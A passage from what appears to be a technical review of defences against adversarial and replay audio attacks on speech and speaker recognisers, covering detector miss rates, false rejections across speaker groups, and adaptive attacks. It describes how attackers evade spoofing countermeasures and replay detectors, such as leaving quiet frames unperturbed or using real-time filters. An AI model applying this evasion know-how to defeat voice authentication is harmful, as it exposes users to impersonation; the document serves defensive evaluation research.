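The first row closely matches the QFA2SR test, where Void missed 20% and the other two detectors missed about 40%. The two groups used different attacks, one against speech recognisers and the other against speaker recognisers, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

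In the second row, the detectors failed almost completely. The samples are small, with 20 recordings for PhantomSound, 20 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 10 for Devil's Whisper. A miss rate of 95% on 20 recordings is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, which would still be far above the miss rates for complete recordings. Guo and colleagues don't report how much ordinary speech the detectors rejected, but the detectors caught most of the complete recordings, so they can't have been accepting everything.

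An earlier experiment with Void seems to contradict this. Void's developers played complete commands through loudspeakers while two men chatted a metre or two from the microphones, and Void still caught 98.2% of 3,600 recordings. But the live voices in that experiment were only in the background, whereas in PhantomSound a live voice supplies nearly all of the command.

The invented four-band example from the description of Void shows why this matters. The running total of power averaged 0.875 for genuine speech and 0.66 for the replay. If a loudspeaker supplies a share a of the total energy and a person supplies the rest, the average for the mixture is about

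(1 − a) × 0.875 + a × 0.66

With a = 10%, this comes to 0.85, still above 0.817, the threshold below which DualGuard flags a recording. The loudspeaker would have to supply about 27% of the energy before DualGuard flagged the recording. Any detector that averages over a whole recording has this weakness.

A detector could analyze short stretches of sound instead, since the loudspeaker's share is much larger while it is playing. But each stretch would last only a fraction of a second, and a live voice would still mask some of the loudspeaker's sound. A detector could also use several microphones, because the voice and the loudspeaker's sound usually come from different directions. Guo and colleagues left out detectors that need extra hardware, including the ArrayID system of Meng and colleagues, so their results don't show whether a microphone array would detect the second source.

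The attack has to coincide with the user's speech, and its success rate fell steadily as the timing error grew. It is also sensitive to background noise and can't change long sentences very much. These limits make it less of a threat to dictation than to a device that responds to one- or two-word commands.

### Attacks without a loudspeaker

Audio can reach a phone without passing through its microphone. In *GhostTalk*, Wang, Guo and Yan (2022) used a modified charging cable to send recorded speech into phones as an electrical signal. The speech contained no adversarial perturbation, but the experiment shows how replay detectors respond when audio doesn't travel through the air, as they assume it does.

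The researchers injected 100 speech recordings into an iPhone and gave the results to the same three types of detector that Guo and colleagues later used. They tried two sampling rates:

| Detector | Published error on loudspeaker replay | Injected speech missed, 48 kHz | Injected speech missed, 16 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQCC baseline | 24.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Light convolutional network | 6.7% | 100% | 63% |
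| Void | 8.7% | 40% | 81% |

The first column is a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues took its figures from earlier publications instead of replaying speech to the same phone. The figures also seem to be equal error rates rather than miss rates at a fixed threshold. The 8.7% matches the published result for Void combined with an MFCC model, not for Void alone. Because the researchers report no results for genuine speech on this iPhone, we can't tell whether the CQCC baseline accepted the injected speech in particular or accepted everything.

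Void caught 60% of the injected speech at the higher sampling rate, although there was no loudspeaker to detect. Wang and colleagues suggest that it picked up low-frequency patterns produced by the injection. At the lower rate those patterns were distorted, and Void's detection rate fell to 19%. The convolutional network's detection rate rose from 0% to 37%. Both detectors were reacting to side effects of the injection method, and other methods may not produce the same ones.

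Other attacks reach the microphone by ultrasound, laser light or electromagnetic waves. Ultrasound still needs a loudspeaker, though an unusual one, and Void's developers reported that it caught all 311 of their ultrasonic commands. Laser and electromagnetic attacks don't use a loudspeaker, so Liu, Lin and colleagues, in *MicGuard*, describe a separate detector for all three kinds of injection. Specialised detectors can miss attacks that use audible speech. Meng and colleagues point out that EarArray, which uses a microphone array to detect ultrasonic attacks, isn't designed for spoofed speech at ordinary voice frequencies.

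An attacker can also disguise their voice without electronics by speaking through a tube. The tube changes the voice's resonances, which could bring a speaker verifier's measurements closer to those of someone else's voice. Because the sound comes from a live person, even a perfect replay detector should accept it.

### How far away, and through which loudspeaker?

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues raised two objections to liveness detection, the first of which was its range. Some detectors worked only when the source was very close, in one case 6 centimetres away, and other papers didn't give a distance. An attacker could avoid detection by moving farther back. The survey suggests that a detector should work across a typical American room, a distance it puts at about 20 feet (6 metres).

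This objection is stronger for ordinary replay than for adversarial audio. A replayed command works from anywhere in the room if it is loud enough, but distance also degrades an adversarial perturbation. The QFA2SR and PhantomSound attacks worked from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Void's developers tested it at up to 2.6 metres and found EERs below 1% at every distance, though with loudspeakers included in its training data. A detector with that range would cover these attacks, but it might not cover future perturbations that work from farther away.

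The second objection was that most liveness detectors contain a trained model, which an attacker can fool in the same way as the recogniser. The survey made an exception for a method that measures very low frequencies, which needed no trained model, worked at 5 metres and had withstood an attacker who knew about it. However, modulated replay, an attack also from 2020, almost completely defeated a detector based on very low frequencies, which weakens the case for that exception.

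*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) supports the concern about trained models. Its attacks on such detectors took an average of 4 seconds per recording to prepare, fast enough to answer a login request in real time. The paper suggests checking for physical signs of a live speaker instead. One of its examples, VoiceLive, measures small differences in when sound reaches a phone's two microphones. These differences change as a person forms sounds in different parts of the mouth and throat, whereas a loudspeaker produces every sound in the same place.

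But VoiceLive works only when the user speaks close to the phone, so the first objection applies again. It could suit a banking app that asks the user to hold the phone to their mouth, but it wouldn't help a smart speaker across a kitchen. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* also recommends that operators never use voice authentication alone, but combine it with something like a fingerprint.

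Unfamiliar loudspeakers seem to be a bigger problem than distance. *AuthGlass* (2025) compares liveness detectors for smart glasses, using replay attacks without adversarial perturbations. Several existing detectors were almost perfect on loudspeakers from their training data but much worse on unseen attacks, and the paper concludes that they had probably learned to recognise particular devices. One method, which compares sound travelling through the air and through the wearer's bones, fell from around 90% accuracy to 75%, partly because the best threshold differed from one attack to another.

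Methods that measure how sound spreads through space lost less accuracy in the same comparison. They depend more on where the sound comes from and how it radiates than on the tone of a particular loudspeaker, so they are the most promising replay detectors to try on adversarial audio. They may also be the only ones that could detect a short sound played over a live voice.

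## How much genuine speech do detectors reject?

Published false rejection rates run from below 1%, mostly on speech that resembles the training data, to 20% or more on speech that doesn't. Even 1% is high when attacks are rare, because nearly every alarm will then be false. Detectors also seem to reject genuine speech more often when it comes from people whom the recogniser already mishears.

### When attacks are rare

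Take an invented voice assistant that receives a million commands, ten of them attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine commands:

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / 20,009 ≈ 1 in 2,100

More generally, if b is the share of commands that are attacks, m the miss rate and r the false rejection rate, then

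share of alarms that are real = b(1 − m) / [ b(1 − m) + (1 − b)r ]

Half of the alarms are real when the detector rejects as many genuine commands as it catches attacks. In this example that requires r = 0.0000095, or one false rejection in about 105,000 genuine commands. Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all ten attacks, one alarm in 2,000 would be real, whereas cutting the false rejection rate to 0.2% instead would make it one in 210.

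*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for intruders. If intruders leave 20 of a day's million log records, a detector that flags all 20 still needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected people to stop caring about the alarms.

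Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated that a detector with false alarms on 0.37% of one large network's packets would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift, because an analyst has to investigate each alarm. Voice systems are not exactly comparable, since a voice assistant can ask the user to repeat the command. The number of refusals per user then matters more than the share of alarms that are real. Someone who gives 20 genuine commands a day would be refused once every two or three days if the detector rejected 2% of genuine speech, and about four times a day at the 21% that Void rejected in the QFA2SR test. The share of real alarms matters more when an alarm triggers a more serious response, such as a locked account or a call from a bank's fraud team.

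Ten attacks in a million is a guess. The true share surely differs between a kitchen speaker and a bank's telephone line, but it would have to be very high to change the conclusion. With a 2% false rejection rate and a 95% detection rate, about one command in 50 would have to be an attack for half of the alarms to be real.

### What AUC and EER hide

Neither the AUC nor the equal error rate (EER) depends on how common attacks are. Both can also be identical for two detectors of very different practical value, as in this invented case:

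| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in order of suspicion, highest first | 90% of attacks, then all genuine speech, then 10% of attacks | 10% of genuine speech, then all attacks, then 90% of genuine speech |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EER | 10% | 10% |
| Attacks caught at a false rejection rate of 1% | 90% | 0% |

Detector B might score speech on a noisy street as more likely to be an attack than any real attack. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false rejections would then detect no attacks with it. The AUC doesn't show the difference because it averages the detection rate over every false rejection rate, and the range from 0 to 1% makes up only a hundredth of that average.

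Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. The performance curve of a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1% looks excellent, but with one attack per 100 harmless events, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. More than half of the 30 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

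Precision, the share of alarms that are real, does take the mix into account, but only the mix in the test. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita used equal numbers of genuine and adversarial clips. Their detector alters each one-word clip in six ways, such as compression and filtering, and each altered copy that the recogniser hears as a different word counts as a vote for an attack. The last column below follows from the other two and the equal mix:

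| Rule for flagging a clip | Attacks caught | Precision in the test | Implied false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change in the recogniser's scores for any copy | 92.4% | 76.9% | 27.8% |
| At least two votes | 91.2% | 93.5% | 6.3% |
| At least three votes | 88.1% | 96.1% | 3.6% |
| Band-pass filter alone | 40.6% | 97.3% | 1.1% |

The researchers preferred two votes because that rule had the best F₁ score, which gives precision and detection equal weight. If ten in a million commands were attacks, the rule's precision would fall from 93.5% to about one real attack in every 7,000 alarms. Requiring a third vote lowers detection by three percentage points but removes over 40% of the false rejections, which looks like the better choice when attacks are rare. The paper mentions that an operator could weight precision and detection differently.

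### Who gets rejected

Rajaratnam and colleagues are among the few who also looked at which genuine clips their detector flagged. The recogniser was correct on 92.7% of the genuine clips that passed, but on only 40.4% of those the detector flagged.

At a false rejection rate of 6.3%, the detector flags 63 of every 1,000 genuine clips. The recogniser mistranscribes about 38 of these, and about 68 of the 937 that pass. The detector flags roughly 36% of mistranscribed clips and 3% of correctly transcribed ones. This difference makes sense for any detector that alters the sound and checks whether the output changes, because the recogniser's confidence is already low on unclear speech.

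About 60% of false rejections stop a command that the recogniser would have got wrong anyway, so asking the caller to repeat it is reasonable. But if people whom the system often mishears have speech that is generally less stable under these changes, they will also have to repeat more of the commands it heard correctly. The paper doesn't identify the speakers, so we can't tell whether the flagged clips come from particular people or are just poor recordings.

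Most of the evidence on particular groups of speakers comes from detectors of synthetic speech. These share some designs with replay detectors but rely on different traces, so their results are only a rough guide to how replay detectors perform. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six synthetic-speech detectors on genuine English speech from Common Voice, with thresholds set on ASVspoof 2019. The most accurate of the six on ASVspoof, built on wav2vec 2.0, had an equal error rate of 0.23% on that dataset. At the threshold that gave this rate, it flagged Common Voice speech from South Asian women in their twenties as synthetic 52 percentage points more often than speech from Canadian women of the same age.

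Accent may not explain all of this gap. Among men, the same detector flagged Australians least often of the five accents, but among women it flagged Australians 40 points more often than Canadians. An effect of accent alone should not reverse between men and women. A few prolific Common Voice volunteers with unusual microphones could change a group's rate a lot.

Another of the six, LFCC-GMM, had an EER of 3.7% on ASVspoof but flagged essentially all the Common Voice speech, so the gap between groups was zero. If a study reported only the differences between groups, this detector would look like the fairest.

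The same problem affects the results on stuttering. Yadav and colleagues tested the six detectors on 21,855 clips of stuttered speech from SEP-28k, a collection of podcast recordings. On average, the detectors flagged between 71% and 87% of the clips, depending on how the researchers set the threshold. But podcasts also differ from the training data in their microphones and editing. Without fluent speech from the same podcasts, the experiment can't show how much of the rejection is due to the stutter.

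Detectors differ in whether they reject more genuine speech from men or from women. Yadav and colleagues found that most of their detectors rejected men more often. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that AASIST flagged 35.8% of genuine recordings of men and 27.9% of those of women, while a detector using constant-Q features flagged women more often, by 8.6 percentage points. With WavLM features, the rates were 9.6% for men and 11.0% for women. The choice of detector mattered far more than the speaker's gender here, and using WavLM would reduce false rejections for both men and women. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), discussing earlier work on AASIST, points out that a single EER can conceal such gaps.

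Differences in error rates between languages may have more to do with the fake speech than the genuine speech. *DeepFense* (2026) found that EERs varied by 25 to 31 points across 23 languages after training on one collection, but by as little as 2 points with another collection and a suitable model. An EER combines errors on genuine and fake speech, but *SCDF* (2025) separated the two and found significant differences between languages only for the fakes.

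The classifier in "Hidden Voice Commands" rejected only 0.8% of accented recordings, the main result on accents for detectors of adversarial audio. That classifier was designed to detect attacks that sound like noise, so the result may not apply to detectors of faint perturbations. There is less evidence on the effects of distance and cheap microphones. CODA-OCC's false rejection rate was about eight times as high on YouTube speech as on audiobooks, but the speakers, rooms and microphones all differed, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

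### Speech that comes through a device

Some people always speak through a loudspeaker. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes synthetic voices made for people with motor neurone disease, who can have their own voice copied before they lose it. A perfect replay detector should reject every command from such a user, since the sound does come from a loudspeaker. Changing the threshold to accept these users would also admit attackers.

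The average false rejection rate hardly rises when a detector rejects everything said by a small group of users. If one user in 1,000 speaks through a device and gives as many commands as the average user, rejecting all of that user's commands adds 0.1 percentage points to the average. An operator could let these users enrol their device or prove who they are in another way. Switching the detector off for them would leave them less protected than other customers.

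Software that cleans up speech can also cause detectors to reject genuine recordings. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) further trained DF-Arena, a strong detector of synthetic speech, on recordings from two collections, including copies with a breathy or creaky voice. The detector then accepted only about 12% of genuine recordings processed with Sidon, a speech restoration program. Adding Sidon's output to the training data raised this to 88%.

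Sidon regenerates speech from learned features, so it probably leaves stronger traces than the noise suppression in an ordinary call. But the second result suggests that the detector must be trained on a particular kind of processing before it will accept genuine speech processed that way, and callers' phones and apps will keep changing. An earlier version of the detector, trained on only one collection, was about 99% accurate on that collection but accepted only roughly 0.1% of the genuine speech from another. Half of that genuine speech had an altered voice quality.

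### Altering every recording instead

If an operator alters every recording instead of rejecting some, every user bears the cost. These are the results for four of the seven transformations in the QFA2SR experiments, which Chen and colleagues ran on two speaker recognition systems, XV-P and Res18-V:

| Change to every recording | XV-P: users recognised | XV-P: attacks stopped | Res18-V: users recognised | Res18-V: attacks stopped |
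|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 85.3% |
| Quantisation | 75.3% | 16.5% | 46.0% | 91.5% |
| Band-pass filter | 70.6% | 42.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Low-pass filter | 62.8% | 47.2% | 10.6% | 100% |
| Median smoothing | 29.6% | 84.6% | 3.9% | 100% |

Median smoothing replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It stopped most attacks on XV-P, but the system then failed to recognise enrolled users 70% of the time. On Res18-V, the band-pass filter stopped every attack, but the system also rejected every enrolled user.

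Chen and colleagues explain that these changes lower the similarity scores of all speech, so genuine users' scores fall below the acceptance threshold along with attackers'. The threshold seems to have stayed the same. Lowering it to suit the altered speech would let the system accept more genuine users, and presumably more attacks too.

Gentler changes to the audio reduce accuracy less. The faint noise that Chen added in the MEH-FEST experiments barely affected the verifier's accuracy, though the attacks it had to stop were already weak. If a change has to be strong enough to block a robust attack, it seems better to use the changed audio only for detection, as WaveGuard does, and give the recogniser the original. A clear command then reaches the recogniser unaltered unless the detector flags it.

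### Delay and computation

The voting detector runs the recogniser seven times for each command, once on the original and once on each of six altered copies. Running them in parallel limits the delay, but the operator still needs enough computing power for all seven.

Commercial prices give a rough upper estimate of what extra queries cost. Chen and colleagues report that the Chinese company Jingdong charged 500 yuan for 1,000 speaker recognition queries and allowed at most 500 a day. At that price, a second query for each of the million invented commands would cost 500,000 yuan, or about 53,000 yuan for each attack caught. With seven queries per command, a customer would reach the daily limit after 71 commands. A company that runs its own recogniser would pay far less.

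Detectors that run separately from the recogniser also vary widely in size. The six that Yadav and colleagues tested have between 100,000 and 317 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the smallest needs 0.4 megabytes and the largest almost 1.3 gigabytes, which is too much for many small devices.

A check that needs little compute could run first and send only suspicious recordings to one that needs more. If the first check flags 10% of commands and the second needs one extra transcription, the average rises to 1.1 transcriptions per command. The second check can also clear many of the false alarms, a kind of filtering that Erbacher recommends for network detectors. But any attack that the first check misses gets through, so its threshold for flagging a recording has to be low.

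### What to do with a flagged command

Refusing a flagged command outright is the simplest response and the hardest on genuine users. Asking them to try again helps if false rejections happen at random. At a false rejection rate of 2%, only 0.04% of genuine commands would then fail twice in a row. But if the 2% comes from a few people whose voice or equipment always triggers the detector, trying again won't help them.

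An attacker also gets a second try. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and the attacker tries again with a new recording whose outcome is independent of the first, the probability that at least one gets through rises to 9.75%.

Checking only risky commands reduces false alarms much more. Suppose that 1% of the million commands can do real harm, such as unlocking a door or sending money, and that all ten attacks are among them. Applied only to those 10,000 commands, the same detector raises about 200 false alarms instead of 20,000 and still catches 9.5 attacks, so about one alarm in 22 is real. The operator could even lower the threshold, since an occasional request to confirm a payment is a small nuisance.

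It is difficult to decide which commands are risky. Even a command to open a web page can be harmful if the page contains malicious software. The operator also has to decide after transcription, so the approach suits speech recognisers better than a telephone line that verifies the caller's identity first.

The confirmation must be harder to fake than the command. Xu and colleagues describe defences that question the user, like a CAPTCHA. If the question is unpredictable, an attacker can't rely on a recording prepared in advance. But answering it requires more speech from people the system struggles to understand, and someone with a synthetic voice would have to answer through the same loudspeaker they used for the command. Confirming with a tap on a phone or a PIN avoids both problems for users who can manage it.

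### What a report should give

The most useful single figure is the detection rate at a low false rejection rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, with the threshold fixed on separate recordings. Pizarro and colleagues came close to this with DistriBlock. They set thresholds for a 1% false rejection rate and then tested them on new speech. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall (the detection rate), and calculating the AUC only over false alarm rates an operator could tolerate. Since precision depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, a report should give it for a stated, realistic share.

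Papers also need to define the error rates they report. Erbacher found papers that used "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events flagged, the share of alarms that were false, the share of attacks missed, and the sum of two error rates. One survey compared such figures as if they measured the same thing.

*Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) argues that a detector protecting a speaker verifier needs to be tested together with it. If the verifier rejects 2% of genuine users and the detector rejects 5%, the two together reject 6.9% when their errors are independent, but only 5% when the detector rejects everyone the verifier would have rejected. Testing them separately doesn't show how much their errors overlap.

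Finally, the test must contain enough genuine speech. If a detector rejects none of n independent genuine recordings, its true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 1% therefore takes 300 recordings without an error, and 0.1% takes 3,000. In the invented example, showing that the rate is low enough for half of the alarms to be real would take about 315,000, more than 30 times as many genuine commands as Void's developers collected. Recordings of the same person are not independent, so 3,000 clips from ten speakers reveal little about how often the detector would reject other people.

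## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can usually get past it, often with only a slightly larger perturbation. Researchers have shown this many times, first for images and then for speech. Most replay detectors and other spoofing countermeasures share this weakness because they are trained models too. Defences that use randomness, or that force the attacker to distort the sound badly, have done best, but researchers have tested few of them thoroughly.

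### Why a good score on known attacks isn't enough

An ordinary attack only has to fool the recogniser, so the trace that the detector measures is accidental. An attacker who wants to remove that trace may be able to. A detection rate of 99% on ordinary attacks shows how common the trace is among them, but not how hard it is to avoid.

An adaptive attacker solves a different problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and s(x + δ) < θ

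Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, C gives the transcript, t is the attacker's phrase, and the detector flags any recording whose suspicion score s reaches θ. The second condition can either increase the size of the smallest successful perturbation or leave it unchanged. The detector's protection is the size of that increase.

Suppose that a perturbation consists of only two numbers, u and v, and that the recogniser outputs the attacker's phrase whenever u is at least 3. The smallest perturbation that achieves this is (3, 0), which has a size of 3. Three invented detectors all give it a score of 3, and all have a threshold of 2:

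| Suspicion score | Smallest perturbation that fools recogniser and detector | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| u − v | Just past (3, 1), size 3.2 | 5% |
| u − 0.2v | Just past (3, 5), size 5.8 | 94% |
| u | None | – |

All three detectors catch the ordinary attack equally easily, so testing on it can't distinguish them. They differ in how their boundaries lie relative to the recogniser's. The attacker can lower the first detector's score by raising v, which doesn't affect the recogniser. The last detector's boundary runs parallel to the recogniser's, so every perturbation that fools the recogniser also crosses it. But this detector would have to reject a genuine user who says the same phrase. Real audio has 16,000 samples per second rather than the two numbers in this example, so the attacker has far more directions to try.

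### Ten detectors for images

Researchers studied this question first for images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which came out the year before the pair's attack on DeepSpeech, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three attackers. The first attacker did not know that a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its design and training method but did not have the trained detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the first attacker, who used a stronger attack than the designers had.

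The attacker who knew everything beat all ten. These are the results for five of them, on handwritten digits or small colour photographs:

| Detector | Images | Attacker ignores the detector | Extra distortion when the attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the recogniser | Digits | 98.5% caught | 10% |
| Separate classifier | Digits | 98% caught | 13% |
| Classifier that reads the recogniser's inner layers | Photographs | 81% caught, 28% of ordinary images rejected | 34% |
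| Blurring before recognition | Digits | 80% no longer fool the recogniser | None |
| Random changes to the recogniser, 30 runs | Digits | 75% caught | 80% |
| Random changes to the recogniser, 30 runs | Photographs | 95% caught | About 400% |

The separate classifier is the image version of the auxiliary classifiers that researchers train on clean and perturbed speech. It caught almost every attack until the attacker accounted for it. After that, it forced the attacker to make the perturbation about one decibel larger, similar to the effect of the temporal dependency check. The classifier that reads inner layers had caught 99% of simpler attacks, so the choice of test attack had also made it look more effective than it was.

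One detector relied on a difference that came from its dataset of digit images and had little to do with attacks. The pixels at the edges of these images are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them slightly. The difference vanished in photographs, and an attacker could avoid creating it in digit images by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. MEH-FEST has a similar weakness in audio, because an attacker can leave the quietest frames unperturbed.

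The random detector did best. It switches off a different random set of the recogniser's units on each run and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They traced the failure to how they had set up the search, changed that, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. On photographs, they still needed about five times the distortion (14 decibels) to fool it, though people could not see the difference.

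### Why detection is nearly as hard as recognition

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that the ten defeats happened only because nobody had found the right detector yet.

Let g be a recogniser with a detector attached, so that g(x) is either a label or "flagged". Call g robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either the same correct label or "flagged". Tramèr uses g to build a second recogniser, h, which never flags anything:

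- If g gives x′ a label, h(x′) is that label.
- If g flags x′, h searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for some z that g does not flag, and outputs g(z).

Wherever g is robust up to ε, h gives the correct label up to ε/2. To see why, suppose that an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε/2 away. If g gives x′ a label, that label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If g flags x′, the search is bound to find something, because x itself is close enough and g does not flag it. Any z that the search finds must also be near x:

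d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So g labels z correctly, and h does too.

A number line shows why the distance is halved. Suppose that g labels everything from −1 to 1 as "yes" and everything from 9 to 11 as "no", and flags the rest. A recording of "yes" at 0 is safe up to a distance of 8, because an attacker who moves it no farther than that gets either "yes" or a flag. If the attacker moves it to 4, h searches from 0 to 8 and finds only "yes". If the attacker moves it to 5, h searches from 1 to 9 and finds both words, so it may choose the wrong one. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

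The recogniser h is too slow to use in practice. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, and even if each could take only three values, the number of clips to search would have more than 7,600 digits. But h needs no more training data than g, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust image recognition is limited by a lack of data, not computing power. A paper that reports a very robust detector therefore also implies a very robust, though slow, recogniser.

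Tramèr used this to check 14 published image detectors. The results for 12 of them implied recognisers far better than any then known. One implied 75% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best existing recogniser reached 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

The reduction also works in the other direction, so a recogniser that is robust up to ε/2 gives an equally slow detector that is robust up to ε. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely matched this relationship at the time. The best recogniser got 39% of small photographs right at one perturbation size, and a detector got 37% right at twice that size. Adding a detector can therefore double the perturbation that a system withstands, an increase of 6 decibels in audio.

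The proof covers systems that choose from a fixed list of labels, such as those for speaker verification or one-word commands. It also holds for whole sentences if we treat every possible transcript as a label, but then a single wrong word counts as a failure. If a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong, as Whisper did on audiobook speech, about 40% of ten-word sentences contain an error (assuming that errors are independent), and a guarantee that leaves out so many sentences is not very useful. A looser standard, such as at most two wrong words, avoids this problem. If every unflagged recording within ε of the original meets the standard, so does the one that h finds.

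With that change, the check works for transcription. For example, a detector that stops every perturbation of up to 0.2% of full scale would imply a recogniser that withstands every perturbation of up to 0.1%. An attack at that level made Whisper get 38% of words wrong, so a paper reporting such a detector would deserve a lot of scrutiny.

The proof also holds only if the distance measure satisfies the inequality above. The largest change to any sample satisfies it, but measures of what listeners notice may not. The proof is of little use for replay detectors, because a loudspeaker and a room change a recording far more than a small ε allows.

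### Attacks on spoofing countermeasures

Replay detectors and other countermeasures can still fail for a simpler reason, which is that an attacker can perturb a fake recording until the countermeasure accepts it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, tried this on three networks modelled on strong entries to ASVspoof 2019. Two were light convolutional networks (LCNNs), a design that researchers also use for replay detection. The attacker knew each network completely, and the table gives equal error rates (EERs) for perturbations of three strengths:

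| Countermeasure | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large LCNN | 3.9% | 6.3% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| Small LCNN | 6.2% | 17.4% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

An EER far above 50% means the countermeasure rated most fake speech as more genuine than most genuine speech. Five listeners who tried to tell strongly perturbed recordings from the originals were right 48.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Perturbations made for one network also raised the error rates of the other two, especially when the networks had similar designs.

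The paper doesn't say whether the researchers perturbed only the fake speech. If they also perturbed the genuine recordings to make them look fake, these figures overstate the threat, because an attacker doesn't control genuine users' recordings. All the fake speech was synthetic or converted, so the experiment is indirect evidence about replay. Modulated replay is more direct evidence because it defeated most of the replay detectors its designers tried.

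The same four researchers soon proposed two remedies in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). They found that smoothing the input and training on adversarial examples both helped. However, smoothing is a fixed step that an attacker can plan for, and in the image tests, blurring gave no protection once the attacker accounted for it.

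Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, made the attack more practical. Their perturbation is a fixed filter, one for each method of synthesising speech, which works on recordings it was not tuned for and can run in real time. They tested it on three countermeasures, both alone and combined with a speaker verifier:

| Countermeasure | EER alone, no filter | EER alone, worst filter | EER with verifier, no filter | EER with verifier, filter |
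|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Filters made for one countermeasure had mixed effects on the others. One made for AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to 23.9%, more than any filter made for RawNet2 itself did. But filters made for the wav2vec 2.0 countermeasure made the fakes easier for AASIST to catch, lowering its EER to below 0.3%.

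The filter hardly affected the wav2vec 2.0 countermeasure and the verifier combined. Panariello and colleagues suggest that fooling this countermeasure takes so much distortion that the fake voice no longer resembles the victim's. That is plausible, but they designed each filter to fool only the countermeasure. An attacker who also targeted the verifier might do better, so 1.6% is not a worst case.

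ASVspoof 5 was the first edition to include adversarial attacks, which made up seven of the 16 attacks in its final test. Some used Malafide, and others used Malacopula, a related method aimed at the verifier. Wang and colleagues report that Malafide substantially raised the detection cost for teams that could train only on the competition's own data. Malacopula did less damage to stand-alone countermeasures, and the best entry in that group detected some of the fakes more easily when it was used. This fits an earlier finding in *Malacopula* (2024) that the method lowers speech quality and that AASIST can detect it under controlled conditions. Teams that could use large pre-trained speech models did much better on all the attacks, though the adversarial ones generally remained the hardest.

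Detectors have improved a lot since then. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial detector on the whole ASVspoof 5 test set. At its normal threshold, the detector rejected 0.16% of genuine speech and missed 0.06% of fakes, and it caught at least 99.9% of the recordings that used either adversarial method. These attacks still cause problems for other recent systems. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a verifier with built-in spoofing detection, whose scores for six of the adversarial attacks partly overlap with those for real speakers.

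None of these results involves an attacker who knew the detector under test. Wang and colleagues explained in 2024 that the attacks' contributors generated and tested them with stand-in detectors. The recordings have not changed since. Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark like this does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

### What defenders can do

A defender can make the detector random, so that the attacker can't know which test a recording will face. Attackers usually respond by looking for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws. This succeeds if one perturbation can pass most of the tests, as with the random cuts of the temporal dependency check, but it is much harder if the tests have little in common. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction because it made attacking a detector with full knowledge of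 it almost as hard as attacking one without any access to it.

A recent defence for detectors of synthetic speech also relies partly on random noise. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a method that adds a little noise to each recording and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise back into realistic data. If this changes the detector's score a lot, the method cleans the recording more strongly before the final decision. Otherwise it leaves the recording unchanged. Kayhan and Yan report that the method outperformed nine earlier defences on three detectors and remained effective when the attacker planned for it. This is encouraging, but other defences have passed their designers' adaptive tests and then failed other researchers' tests.

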